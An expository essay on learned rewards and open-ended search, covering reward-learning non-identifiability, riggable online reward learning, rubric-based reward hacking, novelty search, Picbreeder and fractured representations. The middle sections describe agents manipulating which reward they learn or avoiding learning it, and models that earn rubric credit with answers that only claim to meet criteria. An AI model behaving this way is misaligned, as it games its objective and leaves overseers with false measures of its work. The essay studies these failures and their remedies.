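A strong chess player may want to win and choose her moves well, or she may want to lose and be so consistently wrong about how to lose that she always picks a winning move. Both explanations predict the same move in every position, so an observer can't tell which is right by watching more games, or even by knowing what she would do in every possible situation.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that preferring simpler explanations would not rule out the second one, however contrived it seems. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a short instruction, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Other useless explanations are simpler still. The player might want nothing and just happen to make these moves, or she might be rewarded for making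 exactly the moves she makes. Either account needs little more than a description of her behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a sensible account of a real person, which describes her wishes and biases separately, would be longer. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a specially built one could give any explanation a short description.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people value or what counts as a mistake, and that these can't be learned from behaviour alone. People often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so they seem to share some of these assumptions.

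The usual methods, Bradley–Terry and the formula for inverse reinforcement learning, already assume that people choose the better option more often than the worse one, which excludes a player who is trying to lose. The theorem therefore shows that the accuracy of learned rewards depends on an assumption that can't be checked against the data, not that learned rewards must fail in practice. The assumption is safe for choices such as walking on the grass, but poor when people make systematic errors. If someone smoked every day while trying to quit, a program watching them would probably infer that they wanted to smoke.

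### When an agent can influence what it learns

In the methods described so far, the person's wishes stay fixed while the program learns about them. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent whose actions can change which reward function it learns.

In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. The child gets 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor one. If it knows that its mother would say banker and its father would say doctor, it asks its mother to maximise the reward it ends up with. It would do so even if asking her lost it 1 point under both reward functions, because 9 is still more than 1. Yet asking the father would then score higher under both, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker reward function and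 1 instead of 0 under the doctor one.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if no choice of policy can change the average of the reward functions that the agent expects to end up with. If $e(h)$ is the average reward function after a complete history $h$, then

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,e(h)$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, and this must also hold from any later point in the agent's history. The child's process was riggable, because it could get either career by choosing whom to ask.

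An unriggable process still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can press a button that swaps which side's win is rewarded but not which side it plays. The reward is equally likely to be for a White win or a Black win whether or not the agent presses the button, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent presses it, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

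A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent's history does no more than reveal those facts:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the possible environments. If both parents always agree, the child can ask either one and will simply find out which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

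An agent may also avoid learning. In a grid version of the career example, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes a case where both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until the agent asks, its reward is half the banker's and half the doctor's. It never asks and goes straight to the banker's money, which scores 4.9 under this mixed reward but −0.1 under the doctor's.

One remedy is to base the reward on what the parents would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent can still influence what they actually say, but doing so no longer changes its reward. Someone has to define that hypothetical precisely before the agent starts, which is difficult. Armstrong and colleagues also say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, yet the endless Pong rallies showed why people need to keep correcting a reward model.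 This conflict is less pressing for present methods. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues analyze knows how its actions will affect its future reward, while Christiano and colleagues' agents just train on the current reward model.

### Over-optimised reward models and how to repair them

A reward model can also go wrong without any manipulation, because it is a proxy. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 by training against one reward model and scoring the results with another, "gold" reward model that stood in for the true judgement. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recounts that the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation went on. Karwowski and colleagues found the same pattern in their small environments. Researchers have since tried to delay the fall, for example by combining several reward models.

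*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a written reward and uses comparisons to correct it. The repaired reward is the written one plus a learned correction $g$. In the highway simulation, where automated cars raised the average speed by blocking on-ramps, the method compares their drives with drives by a reference policy. If a rater prefers the reference drive but the written reward ranks the blocking drive higher, the method tends to lower the reward for blocking rather than raise the reward for ordinary driving. Where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, the method keeps $g$ close to zero.

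Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks and on a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. With the comparisons available, the repaired rewards matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, including reward models learned from scratch. Much longer training on the repaired reward did no harm in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually worsened results in the glucose task. A program supplied the comparisons, using the true reward with some random error. It compared entire runs, which last 5,760 steps in the glucose task. A doctor would probably find such records much harder to compare.

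### Rubrics as rewards

For open-ended questions, some developers now judge answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) define the reward as the combined weight of the good criteria an answer meets and the bad ones it avoids, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

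Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the right drug and 3 for stating the dose and warning about alcohol, and deducts 2 for inventing a side effect. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an answer that names the drug and the dose, omits the warning and invents nothing should score $(5+0+2)/10 = 0.7$. If a lenient grader accepts the dose alone for the second criterion, the answer scores 1, and training would not reward adding the warning.

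Mahmoud and colleagues found many errors of this kind. They trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader, and compared the grader's verdicts with those of three leading models. With the weak grader, the share of newly earned credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

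The strong grader solved only part of the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges who rated without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. A better grader can apply the rubric's criteria more faithfully, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. The judges were language models, so this is evidence that the two ways of judging disagree, and it would be stronger with human readers.

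Other recent work finds similar faults. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model in training increasingly produced answers that claimed to meet the rubric even when they lacked the requested derivation. Late in training, all eight answers to the same question received full marks on 41.2% of the questions, so the scores no longer distinguished between those answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that an answer can keep its credit for a criterion after someone deletes the passage that earned it.

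One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout*, hides a random selection of the criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts, and *MetaRubric* revises the rubric in response to the model's answers. Hiding criteria makes it harder to exploit any one of them, but it can't add a criterion that nobody has thought of. Revising the rubric might add one, if someone or something can recognise what is wrong with the new answers.

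### What people can judge

All these methods depend on what people can recognise. In the Atari game Qbert, Christiano and colleagues' agent failed to get past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game were confusing. Their simulated robot tasks originally included a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but the researchers removed it because people can't see torque in a video. Raters would therefore have approved of a robot that moved gracefully even if it was wearing out its joints.

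Raters would notice more if they were experts and had longer clips and better instruments. But a reward model also learns anything else that influences their choices, such as a preference for familiar text, and it can hide disagreements between people with different values. On an unsolved problem, even an expert may have to guess which failed attempt contains a useful idea, and a reward model trained on her choices would learn to predict her guesses.

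## Why aiming at a target can keep a search from reaching it

Designers can score a maze robot by how close it gets to the goal, for example as 10 minus its final distance. Only a robot that reaches the goal can score 10, so this objective describes the aim correctly, but it can still lead a search away from the goal. Suppose the robot starts 6 units from the goal. One corridor ends at a wall 2 units from the goal, and the only open route first leads to a bend 9 units from the goal.

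| Where the robot stops | Distance from the goal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 |
| Dead end | 2 | 8 |
| Bend on the open route | 9 | 1 |
| Goal | 0 | 10 |

In an evolutionary search, altered copies of the robots that run into the dead end soon fill the population. A robot that finds the bend scores less than one that never moved, so the search tends to drop it before an altered copy can get any further. Robots on the open route don't outscore those in the dead end until they are within 2 units of the goal.

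A robot that reaches the bend is a stepping stone, an intermediate result that leads to a later one, whether or not the two are alike. Deception occurs when steps that raise the objective lead away from the best solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares it to a Chinese finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart doesn't free them, so you first have to push them together, even though that seems to trap them more.

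Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows the objective won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. Following the objective therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition, so the important question is how many problems are deceptive. They expect that more ambitious problems usually are, because people are less likely to know the intermediate steps.

If designers knew the open route, they could remove the deception by scoring the robot on the distance left along it, or they could set a series of easier tasks along the way. Both remedies require knowing the stepping stones in advance. Potential-based shaping may not help, because a potential based on straight-line distance still rewards the robot for entering the dead end.

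### Searching for novelty

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones, however far they are from the goal. The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. In the maze, it is the two coordinates of the place where the robot stops. The program also keeps an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when they first appeared. A robot's novelty is the average distance from its behaviour $x$ to the $k$ nearest behaviours in the archive and the current population:

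$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest behaviour. Take $k = 3$. If three other robots stopped 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 units from a robot in the dead end, its novelty is 0.2. If the three nearest to the robot at the bend stopped 3, 4 and 5 units away, its novelty is 4, so the search copies the robot at the bend.

A robot whose novelty exceeds a set threshold enters the archive. Once several robots have stopped at the bend, stopping there is no longer novel, and the search favours robots that go beyond it. A separate check ends the search when a robot reaches the goal, so people still need a way to recognise a solution.

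Lehman and Stanley tested this on simulated robots with distance sensors and a compass pointing towards the goal. An algorithm called NEAT evolved the neural networks that steered the robots, starting with small networks and gradually adding nodes and connections. Only the rule for selecting parents varied. The table shows how many runs out of 40 produced a robot that could reach the goal.

| Parents selected for | Medium maze | Hard maze |
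|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 | 4 |

On the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the target was no better than selecting at random. On the medium maze, it worked every time but took about 56,000 trials on average, compared with 18,000 when selecting for novelty. It also produced networks with nearly three times as many connections.

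Both rules use only the robot's final position, which makes the comparison fairly even. But closeness reduces that position to one number, so two robots at opposite ends of the maze can get the same score. Lehman and Stanley tested how much this matters by running novelty search with the closeness score as the behaviour description. It solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, more often than selecting for closeness but far less often than novelty search using the full position. They also tried dividing the maze into a grid and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Novelty search solved the maze consistently even with only four squares.

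Novelty is also an objective by the usual definition in machine learning, since the search works to increase it. Lehman and Stanley argue in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), however, that an objective normally describes where a search should go. Novelty does not specify a destination, and what counts as novel changes as the search proceeds. Novelty search therefore has no fixed target, but people still have to decide which differences in behaviour count.

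### Where novelty search gets lost

Lehman and Stanley tested a more detailed behaviour description by recording a robot's position 200 times during each run, which gave 400 numbers instead of two. Novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed. They think NEAT helps keep the search from wandering through endless variations because it tries simple networks first, and aimless, erratic paths usually need complicated ones.

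Removing two outer walls hurt novelty search far more, and it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for closeness succeeded in 2. A robot could now leave the maze and stop anywhere in the empty area outside, where a slightly different heading produced a new final position. The size of the behaviour description therefore seems to matter less than how much easy but useless novelty it allows. In the closed maze, a robot can reach new places only by learning to get past the walls, so behaviour that is novel is mostly useful too.

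Lehman and Stanley also tested the three methods on 360 random mazes, this time evolving small computer programs to steer the robots. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the other two methods, but all three did worse as the shortest route grew longer, and none reliably solved many mazes with routes of more than 80 steps. This fits the claim that objectives become less helpful as problems get harder, but it also means that novelty search isn't a dependable way to reach a distant target.

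A person can help novelty search by judging which results are promising. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes a method that lets a user pick promising robots and run short novelty searches from them. This method solved the deceptive mazes in a quarter to a third of the trials that novelty search needed alone. People's choices matter even more when searching the space of all possible pictures, which has far more useless novelty than an open maze.

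### Breeding pictures without a target

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images, picked one or more that appealed to them, and got a new set made from altered copies of those. They could publish a result for other visitors to continue from. Individual visitors sometimes had something in mind, but the site as a whole had no target.

A small neural network generated each image by taking the position of a point and its distance from the centre, and returning the point's shade or colour. The nodes computed simple functions such as sines and bell curves. A bell curve gives the same value at equal distances on either side of zero, so one such node could make a picture symmetrical. NEAT altered the networks from one generation to the next.

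Most images that such networks can produce are shapeless blobs, yet visitors found butterflies, cars, faces and a skull. The skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors chose those images because they liked them, and nobody could have known that the images would lead to a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same software could find such images again when given them as targets. They chose six images and ran NEAT 20 times on each. A formula replaced the visitor, scoring each image by its likeness to the target. Each run had a population of 150 instead of 15 and stopped after 30,000 generations if it hadn't succeeded.

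| Image | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations at first discovery | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in original network | Average connections in successful networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | – | 57 | – |

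A failed Skull run tried about 4.5 million images. The visitors who bred the original needed 74 generations of 15, or about 1,100.

Woolley and Stanley attribute the failures to how the score rewards progress. An image gains points for any small change that makes part of it look more like the target, so the search builds a picture patch by patch, and each patch adds structure to the network. This would also explain the size of the successful networks. The Picbreeder networks could instead develop a general feature such as symmetry first and build on it later.

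### Would a better measure of likeness help?

One obvious suspect is the scoring formula. It compares the shade of every pixel in a 128-by-128 image, and the change in shade between neighbouring pixels, with those of the target. If a feature has the value $c$ in the candidate and $t$ in the target, its error is

$$d = 1 - e^{-5|c-t|}$$

The score is 1 minus the square of the average error, and a run succeeds when the score exceeds 0.75, which requires an average error below 0.5. A feature that is wrong by 1 has an error of 0.99, and correcting half of the mistake lowers the error only to 0.92. When a search starts far from the target, its first improvements therefore raise the score only a little.

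Woolley and Stanley tested the formula by giving the search the right network structure for the Simple image, leaving it only five connection strengths to find. The search succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. The formula can evidently guide a search, at least for the easiest image and with much of the problem already solved.

They also argue that a better measure of likeness would make the problem worse. The images that led to the Eye look nothing like an eye for about the first seven generations. A crude measure might give one of them a decent score by accident, but an accurate one would score them all low, and the search would discard them. In the one run that found the Eye again, the intermediate images did look like the target, and the run took 4,840 generations instead of 12.

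This argument works for measures of how much an image looks like the target. A measure of how many changes separate an image from the target would give the Eye's early ancestors high scores. Using it would be like scoring the maze robot by the length of its remaining route, but nobody knows how to compute it without already knowing the path. So Woolley and Stanley have a good case against refining the likeness score, but they haven't shown that every guide to a known target would fail.

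### Targets chosen afterwards

The choice of targets is a harder problem, because Picbreeder's visitors didn't set out to make the Skull and would probably never have made it if they had started again. Comparing their 74 generations with the failed runs is therefore somewhat unfair, since only the runs had to produce an image chosen in advance. The 1,100 images also leave out all the lines of breeding that led nowhere.

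Woolley and Stanley accept that NEAT found the Skull only once. They reply that Picbreeder should be judged by how regularly it produces interesting images, of which the Skull is only one. That is a fair defence of Picbreeder, but it changes the claim, because a process can be very good at finding something worthwhile and still be useless to someone who needs a specific image, such as a skull.

The Warp is stronger evidence against searching with an objective than the Skull is, because hindsight alone doesn't explain very well why the search failed to find it. Visitors reached the Warp in five generations, so it can't be many changes away from a random starting image. A search with 4.5 million attempts and a helpful score should have found it.

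The experiment also replaced people with a formula, so it doesn't isolate the effect of having a target. People notice symmetry and know what faces look like, and their taste may have made the difference. Woolley and Stanley point out that visitors who came to Picbreeder wanting a particular image often found it frustrating, which suggests that human judgement isn't enough when people aim at a target. That evidence is observational, though, and a controlled experiment would give some people a target and leave others free. In 2026, Earle and colleagues changed the other half of the comparison by rebuilding the site with AI agents in place of the visitors.

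### Keeping the score but limiting the competition

Quality-diversity methods suggest that the objective itself may not be what keeps a search from reaching its target. They look for many different solutions and improve each kind separately, which *Procedural Content Generation through Quality Diversity* (2019) describes as combining divergent search with localised convergence. MAP-Elites, the best-known of these methods, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate in each.

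For the maze robot, the cells could be squares on the floor, and the score could be speed. A robot that stops at the bend then competes only with others that stop in the same square. The robots in the dead end can't displace it, so the search can keep making altered copies of it. In *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020), a quality-diversity search found a better walking robot than the two other algorithms tested, and also found a variety of others.

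A score can thus be useful as long as candidates at different stages don't all compete on it. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) makes a stronger claim, that objectives can solve deceptive problems without explicitly maintaining diversity. Lehman and Stanley had already acknowledged that several objectives may help, since a search stuck on one can sometimes make progress on another. But they added that each extra objective can also be deceptive and can make the problem harder. A simple score for closeness to the target can still mislead a search, but these arguments narrow the criticism of objectives to how a search uses them.

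### The same picture from gradient descent

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, can reproduce the Skull almost perfectly, although evolution failed to do so in Woolley and Stanley's test. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) trained a network to return the right colour for each point of the image. Gradient descent had a correct answer for every point and could calculate which way to adjust every connection, whereas evolution had only one score for a whole picture. Gradient descent did fail on the irregular networks that NEAT had grown, so Kumar and colleagues first rearranged them into ordinary layers that computed the same image.

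Kumar and colleagues argue that the copy has a much worse internal structure. These networks are so small that a researcher can draw what each node computes across the image as a separate picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate nodes handle features such as the eyes and the mouth. The network trained by gradient descent has irregular internal patterns, and symmetry appears only in the final image.

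They then varied single connections to see how the picture changed. In the Picbreeder network, one connection opened and closed the mouth, and another made an eye wink. In the other network, such changes only distorted the skull.

Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation, and its opposite a unified factored representation. "Fractured" means the network handles one idea, such as the shape shared by both sides of a face, in several unconnected places. "Entangled" means things that should vary separately affect one another. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured entangled representations, and that these limit generalisation, creativity and later learning.

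The Skull's history suggests how the difference could arise. Symmetry appeared among its ancestors between generations 20 and 36, long before any image looked like a skull, and every later image inherited it. Gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture, and nothing in that objective rewarded establishing symmetry first.

The difference between the two networks could have several causes. The Picbreeder network started small and grew gradually, and people chose its ancestors, while the other started at full size with random connections. Kumar and colleagues say they don't yet know how much NEAT contributed. They suspect the lack of a target mattered more, because NEAT produced bloated networks when Woolley and Stanley gave it a target. But a bloated network isn't necessarily fractured, and that experiment also removed human selection.

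Each network also learned only one picture. Training on a single skull gives a network no information about which parts of a skull tend to vary together, so its failure to produce a wink is perhaps unsurprising. Kumar and colleagues suggest training on many skulls as a future test. They accept that a network might discover the symmetry with enough examples, but worry that there will never be many examples at the frontiers of knowledge.

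### How far the fracture extends

Evidence from large language models is mixed. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had a separate procedure for each. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues point out that a network can behave perfectly and still be fractured, as the copied Skull is, so correct answers can't count against the hypothesis. Only studies of a model's internal workings can settle it.

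Some such studies do support it. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which had learned many narrow rules instead of the general ones. By contrast, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accepts that deep learning often falls short of unified understanding, but agrees with earlier philosophers that some networks do find simple structures that apply across their whole domain. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links the question to the practical problem that networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones. Some of its test networks come from Picbreeder. It argues that most current learning algorithms are likely to produce fractured representations because unified ones are rare among the representations that solve a given problem.

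If unified representations are rare, training could perhaps steer towards them directly. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) add a second network that learns to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal patterns. They train the first network both to do its task and to make its patterns easy to reconstruct, which favours regular patterns. When they trained networks to draw Picbreeder's Butterfly, adding the reconstruction objective made the internal patterns visibly more regular.

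They also tried the method on a small arithmetic task, division modulo 97, where networks often fit their training examples long before they can solve new ones. Combined with a standard penalty on large weights, it solved new problems after about a twelfth of the usual training steps.

These are still small tests, and the Butterfly result is based on how the patterns look. But the paper, which Lehman and Stanley co-wrote, says that an open-ended search like Picbreeder's may not be necessary for good representations after all. If so, the network that copied the Skull could have kept its target, but its loss needed another term to reward regularity.

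## Choosing goals by what people find interesting

Picbreeder's visitors had no target, but they still decided which images to keep. Any search without a fixed target needs some judgement of this kind, because there is far more to try than time to try it. People usually supply the judgement, and there is an argument that this confines machines to a small part of what they could learn. It has four premises:

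1. A system learns mainly where its goals take it.
2. People set goals that they find interesting.
3. Those goals cover a small part of what could be learned, and human senses, bodies and history determine which part.
4. What a machine would gain most from learning next need not lie in that part.

If all four claims are true, human-set goals concentrate learning in a narrow region. The argument is about what a system never tries, so it would apply even if every reward function perfectly expressed its designer's aim.

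### Narrow goals and general skills

A system can learn a broad skill by pursuing a narrow goal. Language models learned to answer many kinds of questions by predicting the next word, and AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and endgames from only wins and losses. What a system learns evidently depends on what it encounters while pursuing its goal, as well as on the goal itself. But AlphaZero encountered only board positions, and the language models only what people had written. A system's goals and surroundings therefore seem to limit what it learns together, and people usually choose both.

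*OMNI* (2023), which Lehman and Stanley co-wrote, offers some evidence on how far practice at selected tasks carries over to others. An agent in a rich environment could practise endless tasks. One way to choose among them, learning progress, favours tasks the agent is currently getting better at. This removes tasks that are too easy or too hard, but leaves countless trivial variations on tasks the agent has already learned. *OMNI* therefore adds a language model to pick out interesting tasks, on the assumption that the model has learned from people's writing what they find interesting.

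The agents practised in Crafter, a simple survival game. They learned the most tasks when the program chose tasks by both learning progress and interest, fewer when it used learning progress alone, and the fewest when it chose at random. The improvement held across the whole set of tasks, not just those the researchers had classed as interesting.

The skills may not have transferred very far, though. The standard example of an uninteresting task in *OMNI* is a minor variation on one the agent has learned, and an agent that can collect one piece of wood can probably learn to collect two. Skills may transfer less well to tasks unlike anything on the researchers' list, which are the tasks the narrowing argument is about.

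### Where the goals come from

In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) argues that people have set the reward in every reinforcement learning environment he knows of. Even in Go, where the reward is just +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, someone had to choose an exact scoring rule, because the rules people play by differ in rare cases. In the racing game Gran Turismo, an agent rewarded only for progress could follow a fast opponent without risking a collision, so the designers added a reward for overtaking.

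Researchers have tried to let agents or evolution produce the reward instead of having people set it. Mathewson replies that people would still decide whether the resulting behaviour was intelligent, meaningful or interesting. This seems right for any system whose developers choose which versions to keep, although judging results afterwards restricts a system less than choosing its goals beforehand.

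People also set goals for reasons other than interest. They want a glucose controller because it keeps patients healthy, and they may choose a benchmark because it is easy to score. The premise that people choose goals by what they find interesting is therefore true only if "interesting" includes whatever they consider worth pursuing. In open-ended search, however, the standard is interest in the ordinary sense. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) describes the field's main historical problem as how to set up a search that regularly produces things both new and interesting to humans.

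### A small region or a useful filter?

Human goals cover a small part of what is possible, but that alone is no cause for concern. There are about $10^{39{,}456}$ greyscale images of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 shades, and nearly all of them look like static, so nobody loses anything by ignoring them. Mathematics is similar. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) describes the "British Museum algorithm" of the 1950s, which derives true statements from the axioms one after another and produces almost nothing that anyone would call mathematics.

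Filtering tasks by what people find interesting can make worthwhile tasks much easier to find, but it can also exclude many of them. Suppose 1,000 of a billion possible tasks are worth learning, and people find a million tasks interesting, including 500 of the worthwhile ones. A system that picks at random from the interesting tasks finds a worthwhile one about once in 2,000 attempts instead of once in a million, but it never finds the other 500. This loss is hard to notice because people can see and complain about dull tasks that pass the filter, but have no list of the good tasks that nobody considered.

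Choosing goals by what people find interesting may also miss the same kinds of things repeatedly. Many flowers have ultraviolet markings that bees can see and people can't, so anyone who sorted flowers by eye would miss those markings every time. Researchers trained machines on chess and Go because people had already been playing them for centuries. These examples make it plausible that human interest has systematic gaps, but nobody seems to have measured how much of value lies in them.

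Adding judges helps only to the extent that they overlook different tasks. If each person independently overlooks half of the worthwhile tasks, ten people together overlook about one in a thousand. If shared biology or education makes all ten overlook the same half, they do no better than one person.

### What a machine would gain

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, defend the last premise in an objection to *OMNI*. They accept that asking a language model what is interesting has worked in practice, but argue that its output in effect predicts what a human would want to learn next. People and current AI systems learn in very different ways and start from different knowledge, so a machine may learn little from a task that would teach a person a lot.

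If how interesting something is depends on how much a learner can learn from it, the same thing can be interesting to one learner and not to another. A student who has read no chemistry would learn a great deal from an introductory textbook, but a language model trained on a hundred such textbooks would learn almost nothing from one more. A long table of measurements that no student would finish might contain regularities that a machine could learn.

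Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that a language model has no special knowledge of what it could still learn, so it may be a poor judge of its own next task. It may also be unable to tell promising directions from dead ends in areas people have never explored. Herrmann and Schmidhuber concede that all general intelligences might one day agree about what is interesting. But the designers of a search meant to produce general intelligence can't assume that today's language models already share that standard.

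How much this objection matters depends on what counts as a gain. If a gain is any improvement in the machine's own skills or predictions, the machine's best next task can clearly differ from a person's. But the machine could also keep improving forever at worthless things. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions. If a gain instead means becoming more useful to people, people have to judge it. They can still judge badly in advance, because a task that bores everyone may lead to a result that everyone wants. The premise is most convincing in this form. The dull-looking ancestors of Picbreeder's Skull are a small but imperfect example, because somebody did like them.

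### Fixed targets and running choices

That exception looks like a problem for the whole argument. If human interest narrows a search, it is odd that Picbreeder's best images came from relying on it, while a formula aimed at the same images failed.

People can use their interest to guide a search in two ways. They can decide in advance what would be interesting and score everything against that until the search ends, as Woolley and Stanley's formula did with the Skull. Or they can look at what has just appeared and pick whatever seems promising. The visitors who kept the crescent and the doughnut chose the second way, without comparing the images with a skull. An intermediate image only had to appeal to one person at one moment, and the next set of images gave that person something new to react to. Choosing this way avoids deception because no image loses points for being unlike a distant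 target.

It also matters that different people do the choosing. If one visitor who loved insects had bred every image on Picbreeder, their ongoing choices would gradually have become a fixed target. Instead, a visitor with other tastes could take over an image and see something else in it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one line of published images from a face to an eye, then to a frog, and then to a car.

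The argument that human interest narrows a search is strongest when interest is a fixed target. When many people keep choosing, the search can keep moving to new regions, but only to regions where somebody notices something. Picbreeder's best-known images all show things that people could already recognise. If an image had a remarkable structure that no visitor could see, its line would have ended.

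### A language model as the judge

*OMNI-EPIC* extends *OMNI* from a fixed list of tasks to any task that a language model can program in a physics simulator. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed. A language model reads a handful of similar tasks from the archive and describes a new one that should be both learnable and interesting. It then writes code for the simulated world and the reward function. Next, a model compares the new task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it is not interesting. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task, starting from what an earlier agent learned on the most similar solved task. Separate code then checks whether the agent succeeded.

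A task only has to be interesting compared with those already in the archive, so the judgement changes as the archive grows. In one run, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1. An agent that had crossed a bridge with moving segments later learned to cross a harder one with both gaps and moving segments. After agents failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing.

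Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no archive and another that did not judge whether tasks were interesting. Over three runs of each without training, the full system generated significantly more varied tasks. Over five runs of each with training, it also scored higher on a measure of progress that counts tasks that were suitably difficult, eventually solved and interesting. The progress comparison is partly circular because a language model decides which tasks count as interesting, so a version without an interest judge would be expected to score lower.

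The result for variety is better evidence, although it relies on a text model to measure how different two tasks are. People took no part in either comparison. Fifty participants did check whether agents had completed their tasks, and their judgments matched the program's 72.7% of the time, but nobody asked them whether the tasks were interesting.

The tasks look familiar, like ones a person might have chosen. The robot had six actions, including turning and jumping, and the system had it cross bridges, kick balls into goals and fetch objects. Faldor and colleagues suggest that the judge could go well beyond human data as the archive fills with new discoveries, but they leave this for future research.

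### Picbreeder with the people replaced

Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its human visitors with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. In each session, the model looks at 100 images from the shared archive and either continues from one of them or starts from scratch. It then breeds images for 20 generations as a visitor would, publishes one and gives it a title. Other instances of the model rate the published images. The researchers ran 2,000 sessions in each experiment and repeated each experiment six times.

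They compared the archives with the original site's on recall and two versions of coverage. Recall measures how close an archive comes to depicting each of 1,824 common nouns, and coverage measures how varied the archive is. To calculate coverage, a program picks 100 images that are as unlike one another as possible, then finds the greatest distance from any other image to the nearest of the 100. One version compares the images themselves, and the other compares one-sentence captions written by a model.

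| Who chose | Recall | Image coverage | Caption coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on the original site | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Nobody (all choices random) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| The model, default settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model, a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| The model, no memory of earlier steps | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 |
| The model, memory of ten steps | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 |
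| The model with 10 personalities | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 |
| The model with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |

With the default settings, which give the model a memory of one earlier step, its images were much more recognisable than those produced by random choice, but its archive was hardly more varied. The archive contained dozens of near-copies of the same fox-like and fishbone-like shapes. The model also returned to the same few images as starting points far more often than people did. Replacing some of its selections with random ones increased variety, but the images became less recognisable when more than a quarter of the selections were random.

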